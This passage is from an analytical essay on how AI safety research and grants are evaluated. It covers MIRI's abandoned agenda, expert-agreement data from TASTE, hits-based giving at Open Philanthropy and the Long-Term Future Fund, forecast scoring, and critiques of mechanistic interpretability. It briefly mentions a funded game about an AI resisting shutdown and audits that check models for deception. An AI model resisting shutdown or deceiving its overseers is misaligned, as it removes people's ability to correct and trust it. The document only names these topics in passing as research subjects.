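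A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying the project "has, at this point, largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put this more mildly, as "less concrete progress than we expected". Soares wasn't sure whether the team had done the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. The sanitation researchers faced the same difficulty when children in their trials grew no taller.

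Few of the organizations in the cases so far have been this blunt about their own failure. MIRI had reason to sound optimistic, because Open Philanthropy had given it $4.38 million that year, equal to nearly 60% of its spending. It also acted on the verdict. Some researchers left, others changed projects, and MIRI skipped its usual winter fundraiser to wait until it had firmer plans to show donors. But the test was two leaders' private judgment of work that few others could read. If they had stayed hopeful, donors would have had no independent reason to disagree.

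The failure doesn't show that the 2016 reviewers were right, because they had assessed different research. MIRI kept working on the theory of agents, and its 2020 update highlights two new frameworks in that area. The update doesn't mention a naturalized AIXI, though, so MIRI appears to have missed the one dated goal it had given donors. Its change of priorities in 2017 may be part of the reason.

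The advisors' warning about deep learning looks more accurate now than it did in 2016. They expected the Agent Foundations work to help least if the most capable AI systems came from deep learning, and the most capable systems of 2026 did.

In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024), MIRI's new chief executive, wrote that the field of alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. In 2023 MIRI had adopted three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, public communication, and a portfolio of research. It expected to prioritize the first two. MIRI had argued in 2016 for principled theory as the way to safe AI, but it no longer expected any technical work to be enough in time. This change doesn't settle how good its earlier theory was, since the theory could be useful and still arrive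 too late.

### What expert judgments of safety research measure

The MIRI review couldn't show how reliable its reviewers were, because each paper had only a few reviewers and nobody knew the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) has more data on how often experts agree. It tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. On 92 pairs, the best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the expert's choice 60% of the time. The estimated rate for human experts was 77%. Most of the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

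Each "correct" answer in the test is one researcher's opinion. Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals for empirical safety projects. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, and four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals could enter the test only if, after the discussion, one researcher's scores for the two were at least two points apart and that researcher reported strong confidence in both. The proposal that researcher scored higher became the correct answer.

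Often no other single researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues calculated the 77% figure by taking one score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the labeler, and checking which scored higher. Where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%, but this covered only 50 of the 92 pairs.

Both numbers describe cases selected for being clear. Across all confidence levels, researchers comparing proposals written for the same prompt agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement afterwards was 49%. It reached 68% only when the labeler was strongly confident after discussion, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

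If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two experts err independently and equally often, 53% agreement would mean that each is right about 62% of the time. Experts who follow the same fashions or share blind spots could agree more often than this and still be right less often, so agreement alone can't establish accuracy.

Carelessness, such as one researcher misreading the proposal, accounted for 17% of disagreements. Different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave accounted for 23%, and giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty accounted for 21%. More careful reading would fix only the first kind. The advisors' doubts about MIRI were largely of the other two kinds, since they concerned what future AI would be like and which problems were worth solving.

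The researchers also had only 90 minutes for five prompts with three proposals each, or about six minutes per proposal, and then an hour to discuss all fifteen. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. Dewey had spent 100 hours on one agenda, so the low agreement in this study may be weak evidence about reviews as thorough as Open Philanthropy's. However, the proposals were for short empirical projects, which should be easier to judge than a new theory of reasoning.

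The labels do not measure whether the research would have succeeded, because nobody carried it out. *rTaste* (2026) notes that people's judgments of a research idea can change once someone has tried it. Its own test comes closer to measuring research judgment. AI agents read a recent paper, propose five small experiments, predict the results and choose the one they think is best. Their predictions beat a simple base rate, but there was no evidence that the experiment they chose was better than the first one they proposed.

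Checking the TASTE labels in a similar way would be expensive. The human-written proposals that the AI model imitated allow up to $15,000 a month for computing over four months. Carrying out both projects in 30 of the pairs could therefore cost $3.6 million in computing alone, nearly as much as MIRI's 2017 grant. Experts would again have to judge which project in each pair had done more for safety, but this time they would have results to look at.

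## How two funders of speculative work scored their own grants

Carrying out rival safety projects to check experts' opinions of them would cost millions of dollars. A funder that has already paid for hundreds of projects can learn something similar for less money by reviewing what they achieved. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) and the Long-Term Future Fund have both funded alignment research that they expected to fail often. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants from public donations until it announced in August 2026 that it would close. A funder that expects failures can easily excuse any one of them, but a long record of grants can still show whether it chose well.

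### Two statements of hits-based giving

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few large successes justify the total spending. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the case for it in 2016. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so Open Philanthropy considered them equally promising. It was open to funding work more than 90% likely to fail.

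Karnofsky also wrote that Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence, defer to experts or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He worried that staff who had to explain each grant to outsiders would avoid ideas that were complicated to justify, and that ideas that were easy to justify would already have funders. The worry is reasonable, but a funder can claim that its reasons are too complex to write down whether the grant is good or bad. Karnofsky saw this danger and tried to distinguish a hits-based mentality from "arrogance". A good hits-based funder, he wrote, admits uncertainty, studies the case against its own ideas and behaves honestly. Outsiders can observe these things to some extent, but a funder could do them all for decades without a single hit.

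The current statement, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps the example of the two grants but sets stricter conditions for funding. Staff try to fund only people with "clear goals and legible outputs", and they don't fund a project if they aren't sure what success would look like. Karnofsky wrote of a few enormous successes that make up for a large number of failures, whereas Coefficient Giving now expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. The new expectation is easier to test, because a portfolio in which nearly everything failed would contradict it.

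Coefficient Giving names three hits. Starting in 2017, it funded David Baker's work on designing proteins with machine learning, and Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. It was the first major funder of the American movement to allow more housing, and it paid for campaigns that got more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. It also names some misses, such as research on genetically altering mosquitoes to fight malaria, which has advanced the science but "hasn't yet saved lives".

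Publishing misses is useful, but saying "yet" about the malaria work sets no date by which it would count as a failure. The lists also omit the total number of grants. Three hits of this size would be a remarkable record among 30 grants but might not be among 3,000. None of the three hits is in alignment.

### How many misses are too many

Suppose a skilled funder turns 10% of its grants into hits and an unskilled one only 2%. If a grant fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, so someone who was 50% confident that the funder was skilled should now be 48% confident. A hits-based funder can therefore discount one failure, and nobody could refute Open Philanthropy's view of its 2017 MIRI grant from that grant alone.

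Many failures together can still count against a claimed hit rate. If each grant independently has a 10% chance of being a hit, the chance that *n* grants all miss is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 29 grants. Testing a lower hit rate takes more grants.

| Claimed share of hits | Straight misses needed before the chance of such a run falls below 5% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

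Large funders of alignment work make enough grants to test a predicted hit rate. EA Funds, which housed the Long-Term Future Fund, says the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 on, totaling just under $35 million. If each grant had an independent 1% chance of being a hit, the chance of finding no hits would be about 0.03%.

The table also shows how a funder could escape the test. After 29 misses, it could say that hits are ten times rarer and ten times bigger than it had thought. The expected value of its grants would stay the same, but critics would have to wait for another 270 misses. The test therefore works only if the funder states the hit rate in advance.

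The calculation also assumes that the grants are independent. Suppose instead that they all rest on one assumption about how AI will develop, which has a 50% chance of being right. Each grant has a 20% chance of becoming a hit if the assumption is right and no chance if it is wrong. Each grant still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of 29 straight misses is now about 50% instead of 5%. Such a run would be evidence against the shared assumption, but much weaker evidence about the funder's skill in choosing among projects.

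Successes also need careful interpretation. Manifund, a platform that gives individual experts money to grant to AI safety projects, argues in *Regranting in 2026* that a handful of successes is enough to show that its program is worthwhile, since most of the value in giving comes from hits. At the rates above, one hit from a single grant would be strong evidence, raising confidence that the funder is skilled from 50% to 83%. But among 100 grants, even an unskilled funder has an 87% chance of at least one hit, so learning only that the portfolio contains a hit should raise confidence to about 54%. A full count is much more informative, because a skilled funder would get at least six hits from 100 grants about 94% of the time, and an unskilled one less than 2% of the time.

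All of this requires someone to define a hit before the results come in. The campaigns for hens could count as a hit when companies sign pledges, when they keep them, or when researchers establish that the hens are better off. A funder that can choose the definition afterwards can nearly always find one that some of its grants meet.

Karnofsky's evidence for the approach was mostly a few famous cases, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution. He acknowledged that such a list might include only survivors, but replied that the philanthropists involved were among the most prominent of their day, so there weren't many others to pick from. In the forum post *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Hurford offered $1,500, and later $2,000, to anyone who would test the approach more systematically. The test would take 40 large grants from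 ten big funders of foreign aid, some hits-based and some more cautious, and two judges would rank the results without knowing which funder had paid for which. Hurford dropped the idea in that form in August 2017, because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually started after 2000.

### The Helena grant

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to an organization called Helena for work on health security policy. A few months later, a semi-anonymous critic posted *Questions about OP grant to Helena* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can. The critic, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy had once turned them down for a job, found no sign that Helena had experience in health security policy and asked why Helena was the right recipient.

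The head of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work, who had investigated the grant, replied in the comments, mentioning reference calls about Helena's claims. The investigator said they had weighed similar concerns but found "enough of a case to place a hits-based bet", especially as the bar for funding was lower at the time.

One commenter thought the reply amounted to "I did due diligence". That is a little harsh, since it's useful to know that someone made the calls. But the reply didn't describe what Helena would do or what would count as success, so no later event could show that the grant had been a bad bet. Another commenter, who had no objection to hits-based giving, asked Open Philanthropy to outline what the hit would be and why Helena might achieve it. That was the right request, and a funder can answer it in a couple of sentences without claiming that success is likely.

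Defenders pointed out that Open Philanthropy publishes more about its grants than most foundations do and had never promised to justify each one. But in 2016 Karnofsky had said that its write-ups should let readers understand the main pros and cons, the key premises, the process, and how they could reach a confident view of their own. The reply on Helena mainly covered the process. Secrecy may have been justified, because announcing policy work can make it harder to do. For cases like that, a commenter proposed showing the reasons to a few independent people under a confidentiality agreement, who would say only whether they found the grant reasonable.

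Six months later, a commenter who had played no part in the grant wrote that Helena's recent work "basically fully justifies" it. The commenter added that failure would have been only weak evidence against a hits-based grant, while success strongly supports one. This follows from the arithmetic above, as long as badly chosen grants rarely have that kind of success. But the commenter didn't describe the work, and Open Philanthropy hadn't publicly stated an aim to compare it with.

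### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Open Philanthropy's staff can also check their judgment without waiting for hits. When they recommend a grant, they can attach predictions with probabilities and dates, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) reported that, as of March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them, 382 as true and 361 as false.

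The report uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% prediction scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, while someone who said 50% every time would score 0.250.

In slides for a workshop that June, Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, split the score into three parts.

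| Part | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.004 | How far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies |
| Resolution | −0.037 | How well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones |
| Entropy | 0.250 | How uncertain the outcomes are to someone who knows only the overall share that came true |
| Brier score | 0.217 | The sum |

The entropy term is the share of predictions that came true times the share that didn't, or 0.514 × 0.486. Forecasters can't change it once they have chosen the questions. The miscalibration of 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about 6 percentage points between the probabilities staff gave and how often the predictions came true, which is good. But perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.213.

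The forecasts were weak on resolution, scoring 0.037 out of a possible 0.250. That is about what someone would get by sorting the predictions into two equal piles, one of which comes true 70% of the time and the other 32%. This is useful, but it leaves most of the uncertainty. Prieto relays a colleague's explanation that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on how little they know, whereas resolution takes research, and staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto wasn't sure that spending longer on them would be worth it. According to the slides, accuracy didn't seem to be improving over time.

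Staff were badly overconfident in the predictions they felt surest about. The eight events to which they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, so about five came true. If each had really been 95% likely, so few would have come true less than 1% of the time. Events that staff thought unlikely, with an average predicted chance of 6%, happened 12% of the time. This difference could be partly luck. It would matter a lot to a hits-based funder if it applied to huge successes, because doubling a small chance of one doubles the grant's expected value.

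The people who made the predictions also chose the questions and usually scored the answers. Prieto warns that they might pick easy questions or resolve ambiguous cases in their own favor without meaning to. Prieto also admits in the slides to being "very scared" of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim for it. Outsiders could score the predictions, but they would need confidential details and might annoy grantees by asking for them.

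Another problem is that 602 of the 1,345 predictions that had come due had no true-or-false verdict, often because staff wait until a grant is up for renewal to score them. If those 602 averaged a Brier score of 0.29, they would erase Open Philanthropy's advantage over guessing 50% every time. There is no particular reason to think they were that bad, but nobody can tell until someone scores them.

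### Milestones are not impact

Most of the published examples concern milestones, so even a perfect score would not answer the most important question, which is whether the grants had an impact. One example gives a 60% chance that a grantee will hire analysts within three months. Another gives an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy will want to renew the grant, which predicts the funder's own opinion. A third gives a 75% chance that a trusted expert will consider the work "very good" after two years. The closest to impact is a forecast that a grantee will help secure more than 20 new cage-free commitments, which would improve the lives of over 20 million hens if companies carried them out.

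Milestones work like hoop tests, in that missing one is evidence that a grant will fail, but meeting one is only weak evidence that it will succeed. A research group that never hires anyone will probably not make AI safer, but plenty of groups hire analysts and then accomplish little. A funder could therefore predict hiring perfectly even if none of its grants made a difference.

In the slides, Prieto calls the forecasts a "silver standard" for feedback and accountability, available even when staff can't estimate their impact. Prieto also acknowledges that good foresight doesn't guarantee good decisions, because an event's likelihood is unrelated to its importance. The Brier score gives a forecast about office staff the same weight as one about a vaccine. Prieto suggests that staff might do better to spend less time on predictions about individual grants and more on predictions about broad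 strategic questions.

GiveWell has done a similar exercise with more proven programs. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had resolved. GiveWell's researchers tended to state probabilities too far from 50%, so events they thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than predicted and events they thought likely happened somewhat less often. For example, events with an average forecast of 17% happened 25% of the time. The post doesn't give a Brier score, so the two organizations' accuracy is hard to compare.

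GiveWell's forecasts have two advantages over Open Philanthropy's. It publishes them on its grant pages, so outsiders can check the scoring, and some of them concern impact. In January 2022, for instance, it gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would estimate a program of chlorine dispensers to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. When April came, it hadn't updated the estimate, because it didn't have enough new data. GiveWell concluded that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. An alignment funder would find such an impact forecast much harder to write than GiveWell did, since GiveWell can draw on trials that measured whether cleaner water saves lives.

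### Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund explained its early choices in unusual detail. Its *April 2019* (2019) grant report gives the managers' reasons for each grant and often their doubts as well. Oliver Habryka recommended $30,000 for a doctoral student, while saying that work on the student's chosen problem was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on what Habryka saw as the core of alignment. Habryka was impressed by how the student worked, and he relied on other researchers' opinions of the topic.

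The report said that researchers at MIRI would judge the quality of the work funded by three other grants of $30,000 each. Naming an assessor is more than many funders do, but the report set no date or standard for the judgment, and the fund gave MIRI $50,000 in the same round.

Two years later, in June 2021, an outsider, Sempere, reviewed what had come of 23 grants from that round and the one before it (*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*).

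| Verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. The success rate was 48% if the six grants with too little information all failed, and 74% if they all succeeded. Sempere puts it at 30 to 40% but doesn't show the calculation. His estimate is closer to the successes' share of the money, which was 41% of the $803,650, or 33% if the total includes another five grants, worth $195,000, that he left out because of a perceived conflict of interest. If those five are counted as unknown, the success rate by number of grants is between 39% and 79%.

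The range is this wide because the review was deliberately quick. Sempere searched Google and two forums for each grantee and mostly didn't contact them. At first he was inclined to count finding nothing as failure, but when he followed up on a few cases, he learned that some people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. So the lower bound is probably too pessimistic. A short email to each of the six would have narrowed the range with less effort than almost any other method.

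"Successful" here also means reaching a milestone, which is a much weaker standard than being a hit. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about alignment, and average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this better than expected, but noted that he couldn't measure what matters most, which is whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change. A community center in Moscow that received $50,000 did as well as expected, largely by its organizer's account.

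Sempere found his estimate "intuitively disappointing", but added that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Both reactions make sense, so the number is hard to interpret. Supporters could cite a 70% success rate as proof that the fund had good judgment, or a 30% rate as proof that it took enough risk. Critics could call the fund timid at 70% and wasteful at 30%. The rate would be evidence about the fund only if its managers had said beforehand what rate they expected from grants of this kind.

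A fund could more easily build on Sempere's observation that grantees seemed to perform significantly better when they had already done the sort of work they applied to do. It could test this on its next hundred grants, though acting on it would mean fewer grants to newcomers.

### Why the individual verdicts stayed private

Sempere wrote an assessment of each grant and shared the assessments with some of the fund's managers, but published only the totals and two examples. He expected people to find public assessments unfair or stressful. He thought most of the grantees who failed had probably taken sensible risks, and that a bad review might lead others to treat them poorly. His judgments were also speculative, and a wrong one could do someone disproportionate harm.

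These are good reasons, particularly since many of the grantees were individuals at the start of their careers. If people were shamed for failed projects, they would soon stop proposing risky ones. The Hughes institute avoids this problem by judging its investigators leniently at their first review. The drawback is that nobody outside can check whether Sempere judged the grants fairly, or see which kinds of project failed.

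The fund had options between staying silent and publicly listing failures. It had already published every grantee's name and grant amount, and sometimes its doubts about them. It could have asked grantees for permission to publish their results too, or published outcomes without names, grouped by type of work, such as independent research, events and videos. With only 23 grants, readers might have guessed who was who, but this would be much less of a problem with several hundred.

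### What the fund published afterwards

The Long-Term Future Fund kept publishing information about its choices, but much less about results. In a series of posts that began in 2023, it described fictionalized versions of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected. These posts show donors what an extra dollar would fund, but they can't show what the funded projects achieved.

The fund discussed its grants' results mostly when somebody complained. In July 2022 it approved $100,000 for a video game to explain why an AI system might resist being switched off. A forum post, *Review of Past Grants*, later objected that little had come of it. The manager who had evaluated the grant agreed that it looked "bad in-retrospect" and said the fund probably wouldn't make it again, but called such a result the default outcome for early-stage projects. The manager also begged donors not to expect analysis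 as rigorous as GiveWell's from anyone who funds work on the long-term future, because "Such analysis does not exist".

The critics were mostly asking for a list of what the grantees had produced, which doesn't require the impossible task of running a trial on the long-term future. The fund already had much of this in the progress reports that grantees sent every six months. One commenter suggested spending 2% of the money on an outside evaluator. At $1 million a year, that would provide $60,000 to review three years' grants. The commenter also wanted the fund to label its hits-based grants in advance so that nobody could pick the winners afterwards. The manager was "quite sad" about the lack of public reviews and said that doing better ones would be a top priority if there were more time.

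The same discussion shows how much depends on the definition of success. Commenters disagreed about whether an earlier game, made without the fund's help, had succeeded. In it, the player is an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and it attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One commenter said it had almost no traceable effect on AI safety. The fund's manager knew several people who had discovered ideas about safety through the game, and guessed that its effects were worth more than $100,000. The manager also suggested evidence that would help, guessing that at least one or two people would mention the game if Open Philanthropy included it in a survey of how people entered the field.

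### What the two funders do now

The Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in August 2026. Its managers wanted to do other work, and some of the grants they liked best created legal and reputational risks for the charity that housed the fund. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that the name won't pass to a new team because the track record mostly reflects the judgment of particular people. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, takes the same view. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that the organization can't rely on its evaluation of the old fund when deciding about the new one.

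If the record belongs to people, it's still useful because some of them are still making grants. About three-quarters of the fund's remaining money will go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. Evaluators there rank projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how closely. Knowing how each evaluator's earlier picks turned out would help funders decide. Reviewing the 820 grants could provide this information, but Sempere's review covered fewer than 3% of them. A random sample of 100 would be enough to estimate the share that met expectations to within about ten percentage points, but finding rare hits would require a quick look at all 820.

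EA Funds has promised more reporting from the successor, the Transformative AI Fund. It says it will publish regular reports, quarterly at first, with breakdowns that include an impact assessment, and expects the first before the end of 2026. It asks people to judge the fund by these reports. It also expects most grants to "yield no or modest returns" and an occasional home run to make up for the rest. Early reports can't show much about whether that happens, since the grants will be only months old. The fund's starting money of about $1 million would pay for around 23 grants of the old fund's average size, and even if 10% of such grants were home runs, there would be a 9% chance of getting none. EA Funds could still state now what would count as a home run and how many it expects.

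Coefficient Giving works on a far larger scale. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. To move faster, it has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into safety work. It believes AI capable of transforming society may be only a few years away, in which case a slow and careful grant might arrive too late to help.

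Faster grantmaking makes it more important to check results afterwards, because less checking happens beforehand. The announcement describes the growth and the faster process but no new review of results. It treats the dollar figures as a "proxy" for how many opportunities staff are excited about, though it says that impact takes priority over moving money. According to the current statement of hits-based giving, staff still forecast how grants will go and track the forecasts, but the scores from 2022 appear to be the latest that Coefficient Giving has published. Up to March 2022, staff had averaged about one prediction for every $1 million granted. At that rate, this year's AI safety grants alone would produce around 1,000 more predictions.

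Coefficient Giving's strategy is harder to score than its grants. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, describes testing different theories of change, adapting to what is learned, and funding people who disagree with the funder and with each other. Coefficient Giving had funded one group that found language models could help untrained people develop pathogens and another that found they added little risk of a biological attack. This is sensible when nobody knows which view is right. But a funder that backs several rival theories will usually have backed one that turns out well, just as a research hub working in six countries will usually have a success to report from one of them. To show that the testing works, Coefficient Giving would have to name theories it has stopped funding because of their results.

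Coefficient Giving describes one decision that it changed because of something it learned. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that in early 2025 the technical safety team concluded that better AI models had made safety experiments more tractable, so money and talent had become the main limits on progress. The team invited proposals and raised its giving from $46 million to $157 million, across more than 200 grants. Progress in AI, rather than the results of earlier grants, prompted this change of plan.

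A year earlier, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) had said that the first grants were now old enough to show "material signs of our impact in the world". For AI safety, the 2025 letter's main example is MATS, a program that trains new researchers. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project. Its cohorts have since grown from five fellows to around 100, and it reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security.

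This is good evidence that the program grew and that its alumni stayed in the field. It's weaker evidence that the program is the reason they work in it, because MATS admits only 4% to 7% of applicants, and people that strong and that interested might have found safety jobs anyway. Comparing applicants it narrowly admitted with those it narrowly rejected would give a reasonable estimate of the program's effect on their careers. A larger workforce also doesn't show that the alumni's research has made AI systems any safer.

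Funders can also end up treating each other's grants as results. Manifund's leading success story is a $143,000 grant that helped start a research group called Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organization to which Coefficient Giving has granted $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. Money from a well-informed funder is some evidence that the early grant was a good decision, but Resolution's research may still fail. If both funders share a mistaken idea of what makes AI safe, the second grant would repeat the mistake and still make the first look successful.

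The size of that grant also weakens any test based on counting hits. It is nearly as much as Coefficient Giving committed to the whole portfolio in 2024. With so much going to one organization, even if two hundred smaller grants performed exactly as predicted, we would learn little about whether most of the money was well spent. A grant that large needs its own definition of success, its own dates, and reviewers who are independent of both the funder and the grantee.

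## Interpretability and the complex-systems argument in AI safety

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. Mechanistic interpretability, one branch of it, looks for the neurons and circuits responsible for each task. In AI safety, people have used complexity to defend work whose effects are hard to trace. People have also used it to argue that mechanistic interpretability will fail, and that argument has been easier to test than the defense.

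### Indirect effects and diversified research

In a 2022 essay, the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside described AI models, and the community that builds them, as complex systems. They objected to judging research only by how it directly reduces the risk of catastrophe. For instance, recruiting people into a field solves no technical problem, but it can change how many problems the field can solve. They particularly emphasized safety culture, which the engineer Nancy Leveson considers the most important thing to fix to prevent accidents.

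Hendrycks and Woodside are more careful than the research director. They warn that indirect work can drift from its purpose, and say that researchers still have to understand how their work leads to impact, however long the route. But they also say that nobody can run a trial to find out what reduces extinction risk, partly because nobody would survive an extinction to study it. They would rely instead on factors that have made other dangerous technologies safer.

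That is a sensible way to choose a kind of project, but it doesn't show whether a particular project works. Suppose a group runs workshops to improve safety culture at AI companies. If the companies have fewer accidents, the group can take credit, and if they have more, it can say they need more workshops. The group could test its claim by inviting companies in random order and predicting that engineers at the early ones will report more near misses within a year than engineers at companies still waiting. If they don't, the workshops probably didn't change the culture much.

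Complexity is also a reason to look for harm. Hendrycks (2024) notes in the textbook chapter *Complex Systems* that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects, and *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* makes a similar point about attempts to steer them. For example, a program that trains safety researchers may also supply companies with people who make models more capable. Anyone who credits a project with diffuse benefits should also count harms of the same kind.

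Hendrycks and Woodside also argue that the field should spread its effort over many lines of research instead of backing the one that looks best. They point out that early safety researchers concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error, so few of them were working on deep learning when it turned out to be at least as promising. A commenter who worked on interpretability replied that investors diversify to reduce variance and accept a somewhat lower expected return, whereas people in AI safety should want the largest expected reduction in risk. The commenter still thought diverse research was probably worthwhile for the information it yields.

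The essay's main argument for spreading effort is that the factors in safety multiply, so neglecting one can undo the rest. Suppose four factors stand at 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Their product is about 0.07. Raising the weakest factor by 0.1 doubles the product, while raising one of the others by 0.1 improves it by only 11%. If these improvements take similar resources, this model favors work on the weakest factor over work on everything at once. Somebody therefore has to measure the factors, and anyone who justifies a project this way should say which factor it will raise and how to tell whether it has.

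### Complexity as a reason to expect failure

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) use the same view of AI models to criticize mechanistic interpretability. They point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and that few psychologists explain behavior neuron by neuron. A leading model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, fill terabytes. They doubt that anyone could explain such a model's behavior in about a paragraph, because a model that could be explained so briefly wouldn't need to be so large. A simplified explanation would also leave out rare cases, where much of the danger lies.

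They also list methods that disappointed. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, but the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to quite different ones in another dataset. Google DeepMind needed months to find a group of neurons involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and those neurons explained less when the task's format changed slightly.

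Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field should scale back mechanistic interpretability research and "assume it will not work out". Their complexity argument is falsifiable, because a working mechanistic account of a large model would prove it wrong. It would be easier to test if they had said what would count as working out, and by when.

Their argument from size proves less than it seems to, because a partial explanation is enough to answer many safety questions. Biologists can trace sickle-cell disease to a change in one of the three billion letters of the human genome, even though nobody can summarize how those letters build a person.

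Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress them. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he isn't a neutral judge. But the preference makes the argument easier to test. If the argument is right, methods that work with broad patterns should usually beat those that work with small parts on the same task.

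Defenders of interpretability dispute the claim that it has a poor record. Chris Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists cases where interpretability led to better models. In 2013, two researchers used a new method of explaining a model's decisions to find a record-setting image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in a text, later led to better designs for another type of language model. These successes mostly made models more capable rather than safer.

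A reader of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article offered data from a small language model trained on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Of 15 features (internal patterns that each seemed to stand for a concept), 13 had almost no effect on the model's predictions when removed. But three of the five groups of features that tended to be active together had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single feature. This one small study suggests that researchers can start with small parts and still find the broad patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying.

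### Nineteen theories of impact

Interpretability researchers have given many accounts of how their work would make AI safer. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022), written while Nanda was at Anthropic, lists 19 of them. Better tools might, for example, let a company check a model for deception before releasing it, help regulators write better rules, or give skeptics a real example of a dangerous model. In one entry, Nanda asks whether the field needs a theory of impact at all, since understanding AI systems would almost certainly help. He wrote the list in one to three hours and called it early-stage thinking. He later said it was better to have many theories in mind than to plan around one "specific and fragile theory of change".

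Having many routes raises the chance that at least one works, whereas in the five-link calculation for Educate! every step had to hold. If each of the 19 routes had an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. But most of these routes depend on tools that can reliably reveal what a large model is doing, so they would tend to fail together. If all of them needed such tools, and there were only a 20% chance that the tools would exist, the chance that any route succeeds could be no higher than 20%. A long list also makes a field's claims to impact hard to refute, because supporters can turn to another route whenever one fails.

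In a comment on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, made one of the theories easier to test. He pointed out that auditing a finished model may not prevent a disaster. If the model is safe, the audit changes nothing, and if it is dangerous, a competitor may release a similar one anyway. The audit helps if people are unsure about the danger, the tools convince most of them, and the extra time gained makes a difference. An evaluator could look for evidence on each condition. A year later, Shah added that companies might also race less if they knew their rivals were auditing carefully.

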